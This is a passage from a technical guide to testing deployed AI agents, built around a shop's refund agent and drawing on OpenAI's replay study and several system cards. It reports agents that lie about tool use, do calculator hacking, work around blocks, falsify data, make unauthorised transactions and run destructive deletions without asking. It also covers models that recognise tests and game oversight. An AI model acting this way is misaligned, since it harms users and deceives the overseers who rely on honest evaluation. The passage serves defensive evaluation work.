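Replay was compared with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three releases, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where the test recorded no unsafe responses from any model and so couldn't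 predict a rise or a fall. Without that category, replay was correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Replay also estimates the rate itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

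A simpler forecast, which needs no replay, is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). It did better in the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11. But a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of those categories, and nobody can know in advance which categories they will be.

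Six of the categories show how uneven the results were. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
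| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay clearly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, and suggested that the behavior had almost disappeared when it had actually tripled.

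Replay had done better at discovering this behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. This is encouraging but limited evidence that such audits work, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

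### Outdated conversations and unrealistic replays

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. It can also be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. The researchers separated these errors after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

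forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations ÷ real rate)

Suppose the forecast was 4 cases per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gave 5, and the real rate was 10. The outdated conversations account for a factor of 4/5 and the replay conditions for a factor of 5/10, so the conditions cause the larger error. The two errors can also cancel out. If one doubles the estimate and the other halves it, the forecast will match the real rate.

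In the study, the worst errors came mainly from the replay conditions. With perfect replay conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

A shop re-testing an agent already in use can avoid most of the error from outdated conversations because it has that agent's own conversations from last week, whereas a developer about to release a model has only its predecessor's. Recent conversations are also likely to be better than old ones. The researchers found that misbehaviour rates in a typical category varied more within a model's period of use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

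The shop still has to check its replay conditions. It can replay the current version on conversations from the past few days and compare the rate of improper refunds with the rate in the originals. If the agent made 8 improper refunds per 1,000 real conversations but makes only 4 per 1,000 in the replay, the replay probably leaves something out, such as the notes in the agent's memory. Older conversations are unsuitable for this check because the supplier might have changed the model since then.

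If the shop wants to compare two versions, it should replay both under the same conditions, so that some of the error affects both equally. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI replayed both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and forecast that the new model would produce about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting completed work. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.5. A 30% fall is a factor of only about 1.4, so OpenAI could easily have missed it by comparing a replay of the new model with real use of the old one.

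OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software too much since making them. The shop can avoid this problem by running the old replay software alongside the new version for one round of tests.

### Replaying an agent that uses tools

The shop needs little more than the text to replay a chat. Replaying an agent is harder because its tools may now return different results. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and many of them change files or other systems that later calls depend on.

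Rebuilding all of this exactly is often impractical. Connecting the agent to live tools is dangerous because the agent could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. If the shop replayed 2,000 conversations with its payment system connected, it would send customers real money for claims it settled months ago.

OpenAI's researchers had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent makes a call, this model writes the result that the tool would probably have returned. They gave it four aids:

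- **The original run.** If the agent makes the same call as before, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also reproduce outages, which are important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The recording is less useful if the new version takes a very different approach.
- **The files as they were at the time.** The simulator gets an isolated copy of the code from the moment of the original conversation. It can run many of the agent's commands there and return the actual output.
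- **A database of past tool calls and results.** These come from other conversations and show what a given tool's results usually look like.
- **Read-only access to live services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents that OpenAI employees had used for their own work. They showed a judge model the opening of a run and two continuations, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. When the replay used no aids, the judge picked the replayed continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

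A simulated result can be convincing but wrong. The simulator might invent a plausible delivery date that leads the refund agent to reject an honest claim, and a judge that doesn't know the real date wouldn't detect the error. The 49.5% also depends on the judge and the model under test. OpenAI later repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same model as the judge, and the replayed run passed as real 42% of the time.

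It is more important that replay gives the right rates of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. A later release provides some more evidence. OpenAI's replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In one real case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up that may have lost unsaved work.

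Replay results still depend on the graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour for a grader to find. Astra may well behave better, but some of the drop could come from cases the graders missed.

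The shop could simulate most of its tools with ordinary code. If the agent looks up the same order as before, the code returns the stored result. If the agent issues a refund, the code checks the £100 limit and reports success without contacting the payment company. The shop would need a language model only when the agent asked for something not in the original conversation, such as a second parcel's delivery record.

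For deliveries, the shop should use the stored courier record where it has one, because the live entry may have changed since. It should also mark every replay that relied on a live or invented result, so staff can check whether those replays account for most of the apparent misbehaviour.

### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because most of their text comes from real users. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the replayed ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

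The traditional tests ranged from a mathematics competition to scenarios designed to reveal scheming. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognized them largely by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. A well-written simulated customer might be harder to spot, so the gap may be smaller for the shop's own tests.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 spontaneously reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which they call metagaming. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 0.84% to 76% across groups of traditional tests. These figures are for ChatGPT, where fewer simulated tool results could reveal a replay. For coding agents, OpenAI reports that Astra's metagaming rates were almost identical in real and replayed work.

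### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so the OpenAI study also tested a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of conversations from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

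Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, replaying the sample through GPT-5.1 more than a year after the last conversation produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault, as long as they put the model in a situation where the fault can occur.

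Using WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. An outsider testing the refund agent would probably learn little from WildChat, since few of its conversations resemble the task of looking up an order and making a payment.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average WildChat error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the categories that normally rely on it, though this could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecast errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times larger. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

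### What replay misses

OpenAI's method regenerates only one response, so it can miss problems that develop over a long interaction. Suppose the new version of the refund agent refuses a customer three times and gives in on the fourth request. If the shop cuts the old conversation after the second request, it will see only a refusal.

The shop can cut conversations at different points, so that some replays begin just after the fourth request. But the agent's replies before the cut come from the old version. The new version might have explained its first refusal better, and the customer might have given up or tried a different story. To continue the conversation, the shop would need a simulated customer, who might behave unlike a real one. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary, so this is weak evidence about an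 agent that gives in under repeated pressure.

Replaying past work can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its approach can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards. The shop might replay every claim between £80 and £100 but only a tenth of the smaller ones, then count each failure among the smaller claims ten times. This won't reveal a failure that depends on a trigger no customer has used.

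Replay also can't cover uses that haven't happened yet. The shop's spring conversations, for instance, can't show how the agent handles the delivery photos it gained access to in June.

A replay may miss some uses that have already happened. OpenAI left out temporary chats and business customers. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which its software couldn't process. If the shop's replay software had the same limitation, it would skip every conversation in which a customer had attached a picture of the damage.

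## Testing the agent under changed and unannounced conditions

To see how the agent behaves in conditions its past customers never created, the shop has to create those conditions itself. It can reuse claims from the original test and change the conditions around them, much as malware analysts run the same sample in several sandboxes.

### Building the variations

The shop starts with claims for which staff have agreed on the right decision, and changes one feature of the test at a time. The change shouldn't affect the right decision. For example, if the policy allows returns for 30 days and the customer has had the shoes for a year, the agent should refuse whether the customer asks once or six times.

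| What changes | Original test | Changed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The shop's usual text | The same rules in different words |
| Tools | Every lookup works | The courier's system returns an error |
| Permissions | The agent can pay up to £100 | It can pay up to £500, under the same refund policy |
| Memory | Empty | 2,000 notes from earlier conversations |
| Length | The customer asks once | The customer asks for an exchange, leaves, returns and wants a refund instead |
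| Other agents | A person makes the claim | The customer's own AI agent makes it |
| Apparent stakes | The customer mentions no hardship | The customer says the rent depends on the refund |

Seven features with two settings each give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Changing one feature at a time takes only eight versions, including the original, but it misses faults that appear only when two features change at once. The shop can add a few combinations that are likely to occur in real use. Aonzo and colleagues also suggest varying details of the test software, such as its response times and how it logs a run. These details shouldn't affect a refund, so if they do, the agent may be reacting to the test software.

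### Reporting the worst result

Suppose the shop sends 500 claims that the agent should refuse through each of four versions. With invented results:

| Version | Improper refunds | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Courier lookup fails | 4 | 0.8% |
| Customer gives the facts over several messages | 3 | 0.6% |
| Customer's AI agent keeps repeating the request | 40 | 8.0% |
| All four together | 48 | 2.4% |

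The average of 2.4% is three times the rate in the second-worst version and less than a third of the rate in the worst. It isn't a forecast either, because real claims don't divide equally among the four. If the shares in real use are 80%, 5%, 13% and 2%, the expected rate is:

(0.80 × 0.2%) + (0.05 × 0.8%) + (0.13 × 0.6%) + (0.02 × 8.0%) ≈ 0.4%

If AI agents make 20% of such claims instead of 2%, replacing ordinary customers, the rate rises to about 1.8% without any change in the shop's agent. The average also applies only if customers don't choose their conditions. Someone who discovers the weakness can use it every time, so 8% is the more relevant figure for deliberate fraud.

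The worst result tends to overstate the agent's failure rate, though, because the shop picks it after seeing all the others. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1% in each of 20 versions and the shop runs 100 claims in each. There is about a 31% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 4% or more. The shop should therefore run the worst version again with new claims and report both figures.

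### How much conditions matter

One sentence in the instructions can greatly change how an agent behaves. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

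OpenAI also put its models to work in realistic office software and counted unauthorised transactions. It ran the tests with and without a policy that told the model when to ask for the user's approval:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed these scenarios to be hard, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing the models. Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than twice Astra's with it, so anyone choosing between them needs to test both under their own instructions. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

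A model may also respond differently to different kinds of refusal. When a second model built into the agent software blocked an action, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs. When the workplace system created the obstacle, for example by returning an access error, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs. For Astra the figures were 0% and 19%. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the shop should check how its agent reacts when the payment system rejects a refund, even if the agent has always accepted refusals from its own software.

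Astra behaved differently when the stakes appeared higher in a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo explained in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would do, it found no false labels in 20,000 runs. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels.

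The effect of longer tasks is harder to pin down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists losing track of a task over longer contexts among the known weaknesses of language models, and says that such weaknesses remain difficult to characterise. One experiment did measure what happens when information arrives gradually. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a fully booked clinic. Agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments, then rebook the patients they had displaced. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were:

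| | Facts in one call | Facts over several calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent for all callers | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| A separate agent for each caller | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Spreading out the facts lowered performance by about four percentage points, as did using separate agents, but doing both lowered it by 40. Testers who changed one feature at a time would have missed most of the problem. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Spreading out the facts made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which did about 12 to 14 points worse with separate agents whether or not the facts were spread out.

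### Adding other agents

In the clinic, each agent served a different person, but in other tests several agents worked towards a shared goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure no program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

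With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent on safety, the smallest gap of the five models tested. Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite pattern, with a gap of about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

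On the sepsis task, the researchers traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less of the gap on the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification.

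Srinivasan and colleagues also reported the 10th percentile, the score that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. It can reveal a team that usually does well but sometimes fails badly. On the sepsis task, the remedies ranked about the same by this measure as by the average. This is reassuring, but with about 30 runs per version, the 10th percentile depends on only three or so runs.

Team size matters too. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

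If the shop adds a second agent to inspect photos of damaged goods, it should test the two together. Some tests should include a mistake by the photo agent that the refund agent could catch, such as a report of a broken vase on an order for shoes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals they had deliberately made to conflict, so the shop can't assume its own gap will be as large.

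### Whether models recognise tests

All of the shop's variations are still tests. If the agent recognises them all as tests, consistent results across them are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Malware analysts learned little from several sandboxes built on one emulator for the same reason.

Researchers first measured whether models can recognize tests by showing them transcripts and asking which came from tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an early study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found that leading models did substantially better than chance. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 37 smaller open models. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random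 real one, so guessing scores 0.5. They found that 24 of the models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the earlier study.

Part of this skill is recognising the format of an exam. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts that combined exam-style and casual wording with both test and real-use contexts. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The shop can therefore remove some of the clues by changing the format of its tests.

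Newer models often mention unprompted that they might be being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) takes its title from Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply during a test for political sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes such remarks significantly more often than its earlier models. Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

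*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on test awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests is "not always verbalized". Heidari and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for unspoken awareness in six open models. The probe distinguished test prompts from real ones in every model, though it may have been responding partly to exam-style wording. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores hardly correlated with what the models said.

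Asking the agent directly doesn't solve this, because a model may identify a test when asked even if it didn't notice while it was answering (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent that recognises a test may still treat the claim as it would any other. OpenAI distinguishes between reasoning about a test and acting on that reasoning in a way that makes the result misleading, and calls the latter oversight gaming. It has a model read the written reasoning to judge which has occurred, but acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

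Researchers can test whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity and watching what changes. Anthropic weakened patterns associated with test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This is some of the best evidence that recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is. However, one of the patterns concerned fake or suspicious content in general, so the steering may also have made the model less wary of such content.

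The effect can also go the other way. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models to change how aware they were of being tested. Lowering this awareness roughly doubled how often Qwen3 complied with harmful requests but made QwQ comply less often. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests a reason. Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A refund agent might likewise become stricter if it suspects a fraud test and more generous if it suspects a customer service test.

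The shop can't steer a closed model, but it can change what the agent reads and measure the difference:

gap = failure rate in version A − failure rate in version B

Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models and varied what the prompt said about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Telling an agent that a test is real therefore doesn't recreate ordinary use, in which nobody says whether the situation is real. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average but raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

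Other results are weaker or negative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after saying they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and control and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. A high recognition score is a reason to look for a change in behaviour, but it is a poor estimate of its size.

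Discarding runs in which a model mentions a test won't reliably remove the effect of test awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests, then suppressed every detectable mention of testing in their reasoning. The gap between test and real-use conditions was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows only that the behavior can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing. Even so, it weakens a check OpenAI made on Astra's replayed coding work. OpenAI excluded tasks in which either Astra or Sol mentioned a test, and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol.

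Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 bad runs are much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much believing the environment is simulated affects the model's behaviour.

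### Shadow runs

A shadow run reduces the gap between test and use by giving the agent real work without letting it do anything irreversible. The shop might set one up like this:

1. It gives the agent a separate login that can read orders but can't move money, change records or send messages.
2. It gives the agent a copy of the usual memory, so that any new notes go into the copy.
3. It answers each blocked action with a simulated result, as in a replay.
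4. It sends the agent incoming claims while staff, or the version already in use, reply to the customers.
5. It compares the agent's decisions with its decisions in the ordinary tests.

The customer sees only the live agent's replies, so the customer's messages soon stop matching what the shadow agent wrote. If the shadow agent asks for a photo and the live agent offers a voucher, the customer will respond to the voucher. The shop can restart the shadow agent from the live conversation after each customer message, but then the test covers only one step at a time.

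Alternatively, the agent can talk to the customer while an employee approves each refund. This tests whole conversations, but customers may have to wait and the agent can still mislead them, so it is closer to a supervised trial than a harmless test.

The most serious danger is that the agent does something the shop forgot to block. Staff may block refunds but overlook vouchers, or a request that makes the courier recall a parcel. It is safer to block every action by default and allow only those that staff have checked. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has isolated its tests more tightly and added monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run.

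AISI avoided this danger by having language models simulate all the tool results instead of giving the agent access to a real network. But the simulation also produced the mistakes that Astra noticed.

### Unannounced tests

In an unannounced test, the agent receives a false claim through the normal channel, and neither the agent nor the team that runs it knows when the claim will arrive. For example, an employee outside that team buys a vase on the website, waits a few weeks and asks for a refund that the policy forbids. The order, payment and delivery are all real, so the agent finds nothing odd when it looks them up.

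The employee's story needs as much care as the order. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario. The shop can base its claims on past conversations instead of inventing elaborate frauds. It can also mix test conversations with real ones and ask a person or a model to pick out the tests, as OpenAI did with replays. If the judge does much better than chance, the shop should find out what gave the tests away.

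Both kinds of test can affect people and records outside the test:

| What may go wrong | Safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| The agent makes a real payment or cancels a real order | Use a login with narrow permissions, and have someone on duty who can stop the test |
| A real customer hears that a refund is on its way when it isn't | Check replies before they go out, and pay any refund the agent promised |
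| Staff or the courier waste time investigating a false claim | Tell them beforehand that tests take place, without giving dates, and close the case quickly |
| The agent stores a note about a false claim and uses it with real customers | Use a copy of the memory, or delete the note afterwards |
| Test claims distort the shop's fraud figures or enter training data | Mark them in a log that the agent can't read, and exclude them |

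The employees running the test should keep it away from real customers as far as they can. For instance, an employee can play a customer who asks again after being refused a refund, to see whether the agent gives in. It would be wrong to refuse an honest customer's refund just to test this.

### The case for and against surprise

Announced tests give the shop's staff time to prepare. They might postpone a risky update, clear the agent's memory or make its instructions stricter for the week, so the test would measure a different agent from the one customers normally use. Unannounced tests can also show how the agent performs during a courier outage or on a busy weekend, when nobody would have scheduled a test.

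The main drawback of unannounced tests is that they produce little data. If the shop makes 20 unannounced claims a month and the agent wrongly pays 2% of such claims, there is a 67% chance that it will pay none of the 20. A scheduled test with 500 claims would almost certainly reveal the fault. Unannounced tests are also harder to interpret, because the shop controls fewer of the conditions, and they cost more, because each one needs a real order. Staff may resent them if they seem designed to catch people out.

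The shop can use scheduled tests to estimate failure rates and compare versions, and a smaller number of unannounced tests to check whether those estimates hold in real use. If the agent refuses all 500 scheduled claims but pays three of 20 similar unannounced ones, the shop should investigate the scheduled test as well as the agent.

A model that keeps no memory between runs can't remember the last test or anticipate the next, so the timing alone makes no difference to it. If everything it can see is the same, it should treat a claim the same way whether or not the test was announced. It could still recognise a test from clues in the conversation, so the shop has to remove those clues in either case.

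The model keeps no memory of earlier tests, but the people around it do. Malware in a freshly reset sandbox also retains nothing from earlier analyses, yet its author can learn what analysts look for and change the next version. The shop's staff can unintentionally do something similar if they reword the instructions until the agent passes the tests they know about. The supplier may also train its next model on transcripts that include old tests. Unannounced dates only help against last-minute preparation by staff. To address the other two problems, the shop has to write new claims and keep them from the people who adjust the agent and, as far as possible, out of the supplier's training data.

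## Telling a real change from noise and acting on it

Suppose the shop sends its agent 500 claims in March and another 500 in June, all of which the agent should refuse. The agent pays 10 in March and 16 in June, a 60% rise in improper refunds. Even if the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more in about one comparison in four, so the shop still has little idea whether the agent has become worse.

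### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, at two temperature settings. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each small difference affected the rest of the run.

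Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that one model scored 0 on a task in one run and 0.679 in another, although the researchers had reset the software to the same starting state each time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran three agents on two models, 52 times per pairing, on one machine-learning task. Comparisons using only three runs of each pairing would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that a reliable comparison would need 39 to 113 runs of each, given the differences they observed between agents.

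This variation also matters for fraud. If the agent pays a certain bad claim 2% of the time and a customer can submit it five times, the chance of at least one payment is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### How many runs are enough

If the agent makes no improper refunds in *n* conversations, its true rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

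(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The shop's 500 clean conversations therefore rule out rates above about 0.6%. If staff had written only 50 claims and run each ten times, and the outcome depended mostly on the claim, the shop would have closer to 50 independent observations than 500, and the upper bound would be closer to 6%.

The same reasoning shows how many turns a tester needs to see a rare fault. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns. A tester would need about 8,500 turns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a test of 500 turns would have only a 16% chance. Measuring its rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 cases, or 284,000 turns.

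Comparing two versions takes more runs than most people expect. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per version |
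| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8% | about 200 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

A test of 500 conversations per version can reliably detect a rise from 2% to 8%, but it will often miss a rise from 2% to 4%. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern on their programming tasks, where detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 full runs of each agent and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

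The formula assumes that each conversation is an independent pass or fail. When runs produce scores instead, the number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares methods for improving agents automatically. It calculates that detecting a 3.4-point gap would take 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark but 23 on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at the command line. The shop can't use either figure for its own agent, so it should first run the agent several times without changing it to measure how much the scores vary.

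One instance is enough to show that the agent can do something, without any of this arithmetic. If it has sent one customer £5,000, the shop doesn't need a significance test to know that its limit failed.

### Checking many categories at once

The shop might test for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including improper refunds, invented delivery dates and leaked addresses. If it checks each at the 5% significance level and the checks are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

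The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each category then has to pass a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the categories overlap. With this stricter threshold, telling 2% from 4% takes about 2,170 conversations per version instead of 1,140.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes the shop reports. The shop sorts its *p*-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5% and so on. It reports every change up to the last one whose *p*-value falls below its threshold. Suppose the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first two pass, since their thresholds are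 0.0025 and 0.005. Bonferroni would have kept only the first.

OpenAI faced the same problem when it looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* assumes that up to ten new kinds could exist and that the audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, the researchers allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out new kinds that occur at a rate of 0.00286% (about 20 expected cases) or more. The 3/*n* rule would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it covers only a single category and assumes that the audit never overlooks a case.

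### Checking again and again

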